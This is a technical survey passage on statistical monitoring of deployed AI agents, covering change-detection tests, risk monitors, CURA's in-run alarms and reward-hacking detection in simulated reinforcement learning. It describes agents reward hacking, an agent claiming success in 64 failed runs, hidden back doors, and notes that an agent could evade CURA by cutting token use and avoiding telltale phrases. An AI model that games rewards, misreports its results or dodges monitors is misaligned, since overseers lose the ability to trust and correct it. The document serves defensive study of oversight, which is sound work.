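The two cases reduce each task to one yes-or-no fact. A monitor that compares whole outputs can gather evidence at least as quickly, because a summary can't have a larger divergence than the outputs it summarises. Existing tests can already detect very small changes in hosted models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of its first output token. By comparing averages over repeated requests, they can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the model once on one example conversation.

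The researchers followed 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so few of these are likely to be chance. But the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted text to tokens. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

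*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) achieved similar sensitivity without log-probabilities. Its method looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, since a tiny change in the model can then change which token it outputs. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. A public changelog explained one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The stated aim of this kind of test is to detect any change, however small. That suits a customer who wants a stable product, but a safety team would have to investigate each alarm to learn whether the change mattered.

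Even an unchanged model may not match its own baseline exactly. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that two software implementations can give different probabilities from identical weights, partly because they round numbers at different points. In the log-probability study, GPT-4.1's values for the same one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks. If the company generates outputs with one program and scores them with another, Ville's inequality no longer strictly guarantees the false positive limit, though the limit can still hold well in practice. Richter and colleagues ran a sequential test with no tolerance on ten versions of Llama 3, comparing each with itself under different random seeds. Nine produced no false positives, and the tenth produced them in 8% of runs.

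Many companies use a language model to grade their product's work, and an unannounced update to this judge can also change the grades while the product stays the same. *Who Drifted* proposes having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled examples. The product can't affect these examples, so any shift in their grades must come from the judge. When the judge was switched from one version of Gemini to another, this method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It removes one source of practical false alarms without requiring any knowledge of the agent's goals.

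### A game between an agent and a monitor

Harris and colleagues also give a result for the monitor in their game, where an agent collects reward until a sequential test detects it. The agent aims to maximize its total reward before the alarm, while the monitor aims to raise the alarm as early as possible without exceeding its false positive limit.

The agent's expected total is its average reward per output times the expected number of outputs before an alarm. Against the best possible test, the stopping-time bound makes this approximately

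total reward ≈ average reward · ln(1/α) / KL(P‖Q)

The limit α only scales the total, so the agent's best policy does not depend on α. It is the policy described in the previous section, which ordinary training with a KL penalty produces at one particular penalty weight. The monitor's best response is the sequential probability ratio test with that policy as the alternative. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The result is exact only as α approaches zero.

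The formula for the total reward also implies that lowering the false positive limit α from 0.05 to 0.001 would let an agent that really was pursuing a side objective collect about 2.3 times as much reward before the alarm.

### The auditing experiment

To test the theory, Harris and colleagues imagined a hosting company that charges by the token, so it has a reason to make its models' answers longer than necessary. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B to write longer completions of "Once upon a time", with a KL penalty set by their method. The reward was the completion's length in characters, minus the reference model's average length and a further margin. An auditor then read completions one at a time and tested at α = 0.05 whether the model was still the reference.

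In the targeted test, the auditor had the reference model and knew that the reward was length, but didn't have the deployed policy, so it trained its own copy for the same reward and used that as the alternative. The mixture test averaged the likelihood ratios of several policies that the researchers had trained with different KL penalty weights. A benchmark test used the deployed policy itself as the alternative, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Each cell of the table gives the average number of completions before an alarm, followed by the share of trials on the unchanged model that ended in a false positive.

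| Model and margin | Deployed policy as alternative | Targeted test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00; 0% | 1.08; 0% | 1.02; 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49; 4% | 6.61; 6% | 20.36; 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89; 3% | 5.31; 1% | 9.47; 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75; 4% | 4.40; 3% | 6.23; 9% |

Qwen3-8B had changed so much that one completion was usually enough for any of the tests. On Llama-3.2-1B, the targeted test needed four to seven completions and the mixture test needed six to 20. The mixture test also exceeded the 5% limit in every setting. With 100 trials per figure, chance could explain 6% or even 9%, but not plausibly 15% or 20%. The excess is odd because an average of valid likelihood ratios is still a fair game and should keep the limit. Harris and colleagues don't explain it. One possible cause is a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate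 the text and those used to score it, though the targeted test scored the same completions and stayed close to its limit.

The speed of the targeted test depended on knowing the incentive. Even the slower mixture test used only policies trained for length, so the auditor knew the provider wanted longer answers and was unsure only how strongly it had pursued them. No test in the experiment worked without assuming a goal. The experiment shows that an auditor who suspects a particular change can confirm it within a few outputs, but a company worried about an unknown side objective can't train a policy for that objective to test against.

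A test aimed at one change can also flag others. Harris and colleagues prove that, given enough outputs, the targeted test is certain to flag any policy closer in KL divergence to the suspected policy than to the reference. In the worked example, a test aimed at 80% success will eventually flag any version whose true success rate is above about 71%. A change in some other direction, harmful or not, may never raise the score to its limit.

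The company could cover more directions by averaging over a long list of suspected changes. With 1,000 candidates of equal weight, the score for the correct one has to climb at most an extra ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which at α = 0.001 only doubles the wait. If the list also doesn't specify the size of the change, Agrawal and colleagues show that ever smaller changes can require slightly more data than 1/KL would suggest, so the smallest changes are affected most. Choosing what to put on the list is harder. If it includes a rise in task success to 80%, the improvement will trigger an alarm after about 150 tasks. To avoid that, someone has to decide which changes are harmless and leave them out, along with any candidates that resemble them too closely.

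Length shows how difficult that decision can be. In another experiment in the same paper, Harris and colleagues use the same reward and prompt but treat writing longer stories as a skill the developer wants the model to learn. GPT-5-mini's coherence ratings of Qwen3-8B's stories rose with length up to a point, then fell.

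## Statistical tests that raise an alarm for measured harm

The tests in the previous section detect any change, so a large improvement also triggers an alarm. A company that objects only to harmful changes can choose a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when a task turns out worse, and test whether the average loss has risen by more than an allowed amount. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a sequential test of this kind for prediction models and calls the expected loss the risk.

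### Testing for a rise in risk

Suppose a security team reviews every change the coding agent submits. The loss is 1 if the reviewers find a vulnerability and 0 if they don't, so the risk is the share of changes with a vulnerability. The null hypothesis, which the company rejects only on strong evidence, is

risk of version 2 ≤ risk of version 1 + ε

where ε is the tolerance. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the company puts a bound on each. From a sample of version 1's work it computes an upper bound U, which has at most a probability δ₁ of lying below version 1's true risk. After each of version 2's tasks it computes a lower bound L, which has at most a probability δ₂ of ever exceeding version 2's true risk. It raises an alarm when

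L > U + ε

If the null hypothesis is true, the test can raise an alarm only when one of the bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂.

Suppose reviewers found vulnerabilities in 50 of 1,000 changes by version 1. With δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.025, the upper bound on version 1's vulnerability rate is about 6.5%, so a tolerance of five percentage points puts the alarm threshold at 11.5%. If 20% of version 2's changes had vulnerabilities, it would eventually set off the alarm, but the stopping-time bound from the previous section implies that this would take at least 123 tasks on average. If version 2 lowered the rate to 2%, it would have at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however different its work looked from version 1's.

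The null hypothesis covers every policy whose risk stays within the tolerance, so the 5% limit also applies to false alarms raised by benign changes, provided that the loss measures what the company means by harm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, gave it distorted ones, and tested for a 10% increase in its error rate. The only distortion that consistently caused harm was moving the digits within the frame, which looked the least harmful to the human eye. With photographs in three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused harm. They also used simulated data to try a test that detects any change in the data, and it behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift as under a slow harmful one.

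When the risk may drift, the test uses the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a late increase. If version 2 matched version 1's 5% rate for 3,000 tasks and then jumped to 25%, its average would take another 1,000 tasks to pass 10%. The company can avoid this by starting a new test at every task and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. But this guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ tasks, or 20 tasks at δ = 0.05. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which on average detects larger increases in loss sooner.

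Very rare harms are still hard to detect. If version 1 left no back doors in 1,000 reviewed tasks, the upper bound on its rate would still be about 0.37%. Even with zero tolerance, a version 2 that left a back door in one of every 10,000 tasks would stay below the alarm line indefinitely. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the company would need about 37,000 clean tasks from version 1, or two years of work at 50 tasks a day. The method also allows the company to set a fixed limit instead, but it would still have to wait for back doors to appear. The test is therefore more useful for moderate harms that happen often.

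### When the true outcome is late or unknown

The test needs the true loss for at least some tasks, which may not be known for months if a vulnerability goes unnoticed. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors and track how many cases have a predicted error above a calibrated threshold. The second model can be fairly inaccurate as long as it usually ranks bad cases above good ones. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the share of cases the second model wrongly marks as high-error is no larger in use than in the calibration data.

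On 7,273 artificial shifts in four datasets, this method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which put the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But the comparison is uneven, because a shift counted as harmful if the same method would have flagged it using the true errors. This made 2,971 shifts harmful for the first method and 1,218 for the second, and when more shifts are harmful, a smaller share of alarms will be false even if the method is no better. If these averages held for all the shifts pooled together, the two methods would have raised false alarms on about 7% and 9% of the harmless shifts.

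Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income using 2014 US census data from one state, then applied them to other states and years. Their method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler method caught 1% of the harmful shifts.

An upgraded agent could easily break the assumption behind the guarantee. If the company gives version 2 harder bugs because version 2 is better at fixing them, an error predictor trained on version 1 will predict failures that don't happen. The predictor could also miss new harms, since it can't learn to detect back doors from a version that never left any.

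*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by using a few true labels. Most cases have only a label from a labelling model, which can be a language model, and the rest also have a true label from a person. The risk estimate is the average loss under the model's labels plus a correction. The correction is the average of the true loss minus the model-labelled loss on the cases that have both labels. The estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is, but a better model makes it less noisy.

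One test of the method used a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true risk passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone. Using GPT-4.1 as the labelling model brought the alarm forward to about step 450, which was still about 170 steps after the risk passed its limit.

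### When the work changes

Work that differs from the work in the baseline can also set off an alarm. For example, the company might start sending the agent more website bugs and fewer database bugs. The method in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to such changes by giving more weight to baseline cases that resemble the new inputs. It then tests whether the new outcomes still fit the reweighted baseline. A second test uses only the inputs. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the first test does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

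In one experiment with medical survey data, a change in the inputs made the standard model's prediction ranges contain the true value more often. A standard test for change raised an alarm on this improvement, but WATCH did not. With brightened photographs, the standard test raised an alarm at the mildest of three levels of brightening, while WATCH did so only at the most severe.

WATCH also detected harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. On three datasets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, while the other test took 537, 603 and 803. Both had the same 1% limit on false alarms.

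Part of that speed comes from testing a different hypothesis. WATCH accumulates evidence from unusually small errors as well as unusually large ones, so it could also raise an alarm if the relation changed for the better. Prinster and colleagues consider changes in the relation generally harmful, which is reasonable when the model stays fixed and the world changes. But when the company replaces version 1 with version 2, it hopes to improve the relation between bugs and fixes, and WATCH can't prevent false alarms caused by that improvement as it can those caused by new work.

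### Setting a tolerance for language models

For language models, Richter and colleagues replace the loss with a behaviour score between 0 and 1, such as the toxicity of a reply. The auditor sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current model, scores both replies, and bets on how the scores will differ, using a small neural network trained on earlier scores. The stake grows when the bets succeed, and the auditor raises an alarm when it reaches 20 times its starting value, which limits false positives to 5%. The tolerance is subtracted from the return on each bet. A tolerance of 0.0072 reduces the stake by about 0.7% on every prompt, so differences smaller than the tolerance can't make the stake grow in the long run.

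With zero tolerance, the researchers compared three unchanged models with themselves and found false positives in fewer than 5% of runs. They then removed the models' safety training to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, they detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and they needed fewer prompts to detect more altered versions.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, all of which made it more toxic. The most toxic model, trained on a set that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. When the tolerance equaled the effect of changing the model's sampling settings, the test detected all five models in every run. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each model's true distance from the baseline. For one model, at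 two tolerance settings, three of 24 runs raised an alarm although the change was within the tolerance. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the test.

The same test can also raise an alarm about an improvement. To audit translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt, which raised Llama 3's average quality score from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a better translator that scored 0.297. The test raised an alarm in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts. Its measure of distance is the same for a rise and a fall in quality, so a company that objects only to worse translations would have to check the direction of the change separately.

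The tolerance is how much additional harm is acceptable without an investigation. If the agent submits 50 changes a day, a tolerance of five percentage points allows 2.5 more vulnerable changes a day, or about 900 a year. A smaller tolerance would catch more harm but raise alarms about changes the company might consider trivial. Richter and colleagues base their tolerance on variation that users already accept, such as the effect of rewording a prompt. That gives the number a practical meaning, but it doesn't show that equally large variation from another cause would be harmless.

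### Alarms during a single run

The methods described so far look for a trend across many tasks, whereas *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch a failing run before it ends. The researchers monitored an agent operating a desktop computer on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The agent fully solved 290. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. The researchers found no evidence of strategic deception, but the agent's own reports were a poor way to detect failure.

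CURA instead keeps a running total of signs of trouble, such as heavy token use, phrases like "going in circles", and unexpected screens. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs so that, with 95% confidence, the share of successful runs CURA flags stays within a stated budget. The table gives the results for three budgets, with precision calculated from the 71 failures and 290 successes.

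| False-alarm budget | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Median warning before the run ended | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 74% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 61% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 48% |

These budgets limit practical false alarms because they apply to runs that succeeded. Precision is high partly because about one run in five failed. Token count alone also provided much of the signal. At the 10% budget, an alarm based only on token count caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for CURA on held-out data.

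The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. With a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, stopping every flagged run would have saved 28% of the tokens but reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. In another experiment, a stronger model advised the agent after an alarm. Of 46 successful runs that had set off false alarms, 38 succeeded again when rerun this way.

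Some failures gave no behavioural signal. At the 10% budget, CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on media-player or document tasks. The missed runs typically ended quickly with a confident wrong answer. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but it had based the plan on wrong assumptions about the required style, and the run would have scored 0.29. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. The researchers also warn that an agent trying to evade the monitor could use fewer tokens and avoid the telltale phrases.

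*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar calibration to detect wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and toxic or malicious conversations. It sets a threshold that limits the share of safe sequences flagged, and raises an alarm when the current step's score falls below that threshold.

### Updating the reference

When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one but kept the old threshold, the false positive rate tripled because the stronger planner had changed what a normal successful run looked like. They therefore recommend recalibrating the threshold after any such change, using successful runs of the new system.

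*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) provides evidence for recalibration in a different setting, where a smaller language model replaced a larger one. The new model's error rate was 9.9% when the model was calibrated on fresh data, which met the 10% target, and 16.4% when it was calibrated on the old model's scores.

Each new baseline can also add to the overall chance of a false alarm. If the company starts a new test with a 5% false-positive limit after each of 20 updates, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one statistical false positive could reach 64%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* instead sets a single limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. In a simulation with 100 updates and a limit of 10%, false alarms occurred in 4.9% of runs.

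The main objection to updating the baseline is that it can make slow harm look normal. Suppose the company compares each new version with the one before it and allows the vulnerability rate to rise by five percentage points each time. After ten approved versions, the rate could have gone from 5% to 55% without ever exceeding the tolerance in a single comparison. Setting the tolerance to zero wouldn't fully solve this, because each test can still miss a small rise.

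Researchers on medical software call such gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated rules for approving successive updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules with no guarantee on their error rates. Two rules with such guarantees controlled it and still approved most of the beneficial updates. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which would not be the case at a hospital whose patients change over time.

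A company can reduce the problem by recalibrating what counts as a normal run after each approved update, while keeping the acceptable vulnerability rate fixed at version 1's rate plus a set tolerance. Ten small rises would then count towards the same limit. If the work gets harder, even a sound agent may exceed that limit, so the company would need to rerun version 1 on the new tasks before blaming the update. It also has to choose which earlier version to use as the reference for the limit.

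### Harm outside the chosen score

All these methods require someone to choose a loss or behaviour score in advance. If version 2 writes secure code but copies customer records to an outside server, a test that scores vulnerabilities won't raise an alarm. Richter and colleagues note that their audit isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as back doors, which may never appear on the test prompts. They add that measuring deception or deliberate underperformance is still an open problem.

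Adding more losses weakens the test only slightly, as does lengthening the list of suspected changes in the previous section, but the company has to think of each harm and find a reliable way to measure it.

An average loss can also hide a new harm behind an improvement. Suppose version 2 makes fewer mistakes, so accidental vulnerabilities fall from 5% of changes to 2%, but it also puts deliberate back doors in another 1%. If the reviewers record both as vulnerabilities, the total falls from 5% to 3% and the test raises no alarm. A separate loss for back doors would reveal the increase, but only if the reviewers could tell a back door from an accidental mistake.

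## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents in simulation

In a simulated world, researchers decide what counts as harm and can measure all of it, so they can test whether distance from a reference policy separates bad changes from good ones. These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The researchers write a true reward function, which covers everything that matters in the simulated world, and a proxy, which gets part of it wrong. They train the agent on the proxy alone, then use the true reward to label the result. An agent that gains proxy reward while losing true reward is reward hacking.

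Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxies for four simulators: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. In one traffic task, a computer-controlled car must merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, but agents with larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which let the highway traffic keep its speed and left the ramp cars stuck. True reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and under four of those it fell abruptly as the network grew.

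### Polynomaly

Such a fall is hard to predict from the trend among smaller agents, so Pan and colleagues proposed monitoring for it and built a benchmark called Polynomaly. Each of its five tasks has a reference policy (a small or medium-sized network with acceptable true reward) and 10 to 23 policies of various sizes. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team left out ambiguous policies. A detector has to recover these labels without access to the true reward. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) later applied the same framing to reward hacks in code.

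The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the reference policy in the same situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which, unlike KL divergence, stay finite even when one policy takes an action the other never takes. A policy's score is either the mean of these distances over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

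Each percentage in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
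| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The mean distances did best on three of the traffic tasks and poorly on the other two tasks, where the range did best. Without labelled examples of harm, a monitoring team wouldn't know which detector to use.

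Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first traffic task, all three detectors reached 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies, seven of which are problematic. On the bottleneck task, the best score of 0.900 corresponds to flagging all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones.

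The range detector did much better on COVID. Its F-1 score of 0.923 means it could catch all six problematic policies with one false alarm among the seven acceptable ones. But it correctly ranked only 37 of the 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so the falsely flagged policy must have scored higher than five of the six problematic ones. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging it would have missed those five.

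A large network can make distinctions that a small one can't represent, so it may act differently from the reference policy whether it does better or worse. In the task whose reward measured speed instead of commute time, the reference policy had a single layer of four units. Such a policy would assign low probability both to much of what a skilled driver does and to stopping on the ramp.

In Riverraid, which is not part of Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger agents generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still while the game went on. Both behaviours would look unusual compared with a small reference policy that can neither fly well nor find the bug.

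In the COVID task, the larger agent imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did badly on the true reward because that reward included the political cost of restricting people before they could see a reason for it. Without that cost, the same policy, at the same distance from the reference, could have been labelled an improvement.

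### Comparing where policies go

Polynomaly's detectors compare what two policies would do in the same situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare how often the policies reach each situation as well. They use the occupancy measure, which gives the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

The sum runs over time steps t, and the last factor is 1 when the agent is in that state taking that action and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight, and 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over its occupancy measure.

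Two policies can choose similar actions but spend very different shares of their time in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a good state, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of slipping permanently into a bad one. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy spends about half of its discounted time in each state. A policy with a 2% chance of slipping spends about two-thirds of its discounted time in the bad state, although its action divergence in the good state is only 0.004 nats per step. Summed over the first 100 steps, the divergence is about 0.17 nats, which is easier to notice than the per-step average.

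Laidlaw and colleagues found a case of this in the insulin simulator. Their proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and one policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference did. Its typical actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that a penalty on the average action divergence can't guarantee any improvement in true reward. For any form and strength of the penalty, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised proxy but earns a lower true reward.

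The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the reply is the only action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools. The company's coding agent is one of these, so a monitor that compares only its next actions could miss slow drift in the repository's state.

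### The chi-squared bound

The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures P of the new policy and Q of the reference is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(s, a)² / Q(s, a) − 1

or the average ratio P/Q under the new policy, minus one. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to limit how far proxy and true reward can come apart. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference visits, weighted by how often it visits them. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A car parked on the ramp breaks that link, but human drivers almost never park there, so it hardly affects r.

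Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · [ g − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

provided the new policy never does anything that the reference never does. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a chi-squared divergence of 1.44, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6 · 1.2)/0.8, or 0.35 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4 the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward could have fallen.

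A monitor could use this bound to avoid false alarms, because a positive bound means the new policy is better than the reference on average, even if its behaviour looks unfamiliar. A negative bound doesn't show whether the new policy is better or worse. However, r depends on the true reward, which a company usually can't observe in full. Like the average loss in the previous section, the bound can also miss a new harm that an improvement offsets.

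Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this guarantee weak and, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive another from the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. In the example, it raises the limit from 0.35 to about 0.40. But both bounds become positive at the same divergence, about 2.8 here, so the new one doesn't clear any additional policies. Liu and colleagues also point out that the correlation puts no limit on the true reward in places the reference never visits, so a policy that goes there could do any amount of damage.

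### How much the agents improved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this theory in five environments. In three, the reference policy imitated an existing strategy: a standard model of human driving, a tuned insulin controller, or a mix of hand-written and real government responses to COVID. The fourth was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes and can earn proxy reward by standing in a spot that makes them all look watered. In the fifth, they trained a language model on a reward learned from human preferences and used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

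For the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues reverse the rewards used earlier by Pan and colleagues, who took health risk as the proxy and treatment cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues take the patient's health as the true reward, so an agent that spends more on insulin and keeps the patient healthier could count as an improvement in their study but as a reward hacker in the earlier one.

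The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better. Rewards for traffic and insulin are in thousands. The last column shows how far the occupancy penalty closed the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | Best action penalty | Best chi-squared occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward | Gap closed |
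|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 | 16% |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not run | – |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the reference in every environment. With the occupancy penalty, the trained policy beat the reference in all four environments where that penalty differs from an action penalty. The action penalty worked nearly as well in traffic, but brought almost no gain for COVID and none for insulin. On the tomato grid, the agent trained with the occupancy penalty also beat the one trained on the true reward, which suggests that training on the true reward hadn't found the best policy.

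For the language model, the chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81. The two differed more clearly in how much results varied between training runs. GPT-4o-mini preferred the chi-squared models' answers to the reference's in 52% to 54% of cases. For the KL models, the range was 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

These results use the best penalty weight, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A company couldn't do that, and a poorly chosen weight can give a much lower true reward. In traffic, a weight one quarter of the best gave a true reward of −54.35, almost as bad as having no penalty. For insulin, the strongest chi-squared penalty gave −113.3, well below the reference policy. In theory, a penalty that strong should have been safe, so the training, which only estimates the divergence, probably didn't optimise the penalised reward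 well.

### Weak references

If the reference is weak, a much better policy has to move a long way from it, so a limit on distance may be useful only when the reference is already capable. The theory in *Correlated Proxies* partly supports this objection. The bound doesn't apply if improvement requires visiting a state that the reference never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every r between 0 and 1, some environment allows both rewards to improve while the bound never rises above zero, even if the policy keeps to states and actions that occur under the reference.

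Their experiments show that the reference doesn't have to be close to optimal. The traffic reference had about 2.5 times the cost of an agent trained on the true reward, and the insulin reference 1.7 times, yet the penalised agents closed more than 80% of each gap. The COVID reference had 4.6 times the cost, and the agents closed only 16% of that gap. This result fits the objection, though three simulators are too few to establish a trend. All the references could already do their tasks, so the experiments don't cover an agent that succeeds where its reference almost always fails.

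In principle the bound can cover such an agent. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that version 1 of the coding agent finds a better fix once in a million runs and version 2 finds it in 30% of runs. The chi-squared divergence is about 90,000, so with r = 0.8 the bound subtracts 180 standard deviations. If the proxy counts better fixes, though, version 2's gain is 300 standard deviations, because the count hardly varies under version 1, and the bound is well above zero. But r then depends almost entirely on successes that occur once in a million runs, so the company would need millions of runs to estimate it.

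Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested the objection more directly. In four small grid worlds, they trained a safe reference, a reward-hacking policy and a policy that did well on the true reward. They then checked whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the good policy above the other two. The weight must be low enough that the good policy's reward outweighs the penalty for its distance from the reference, but high enough that the hacking policy's reward doesn't outweigh its own penalty.

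Often no such weight exists. Suppose the good policy gains 4 units of proxy reward at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy gains 10 units at a distance of 4. The weight must be below 2 for the good policy to score better than the reference policy, but above 3 for it to score better than the hacking policy. Opryshko and colleagues tried 16 combinations of grid world, divergence and method of adding randomness to the policies, with ten training runs each. In nine combinations no run had a suitable weight, and in only two did every run have one.

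One of the four worlds was another version of the tomato task, where at most 30% of runs had a suitable weight. The penalty had worked well on the tomato grid in *Correlated Proxies*, but the reference there was a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained in a world without the deceptive spot. This difference again suggests that the reference's quality matters, though they ranked three fixed policies instead of training new ones under the penalty. Their test is also harder to pass than the one a monitor faces. In the example above, an alarm at a distance of 3 would separate the two policies, although no penalty weight does.

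The same study includes a small false-alarm test. Opryshko and colleagues propose a filter that predicts how each surprising experience would change the agent's policy and rejects the experience if the changed policy would do worse on a learned estimate of reward. In one grid world, an unexpected bonus of 5 points draws the agent away from its task. In a control version, the agent can collect the bonus while doing the task properly. The filter rejected the harmful bonus and accepted the harmless one. In the harmful version, a simpler rule that rejected every experience with a surprising reward also discarded useful ones, and the agent never reached the best performance. Opryshko and colleagues' filter needs training examples free of reward hacking, and it became less reliable when only the number of supervisors on the grid changed.

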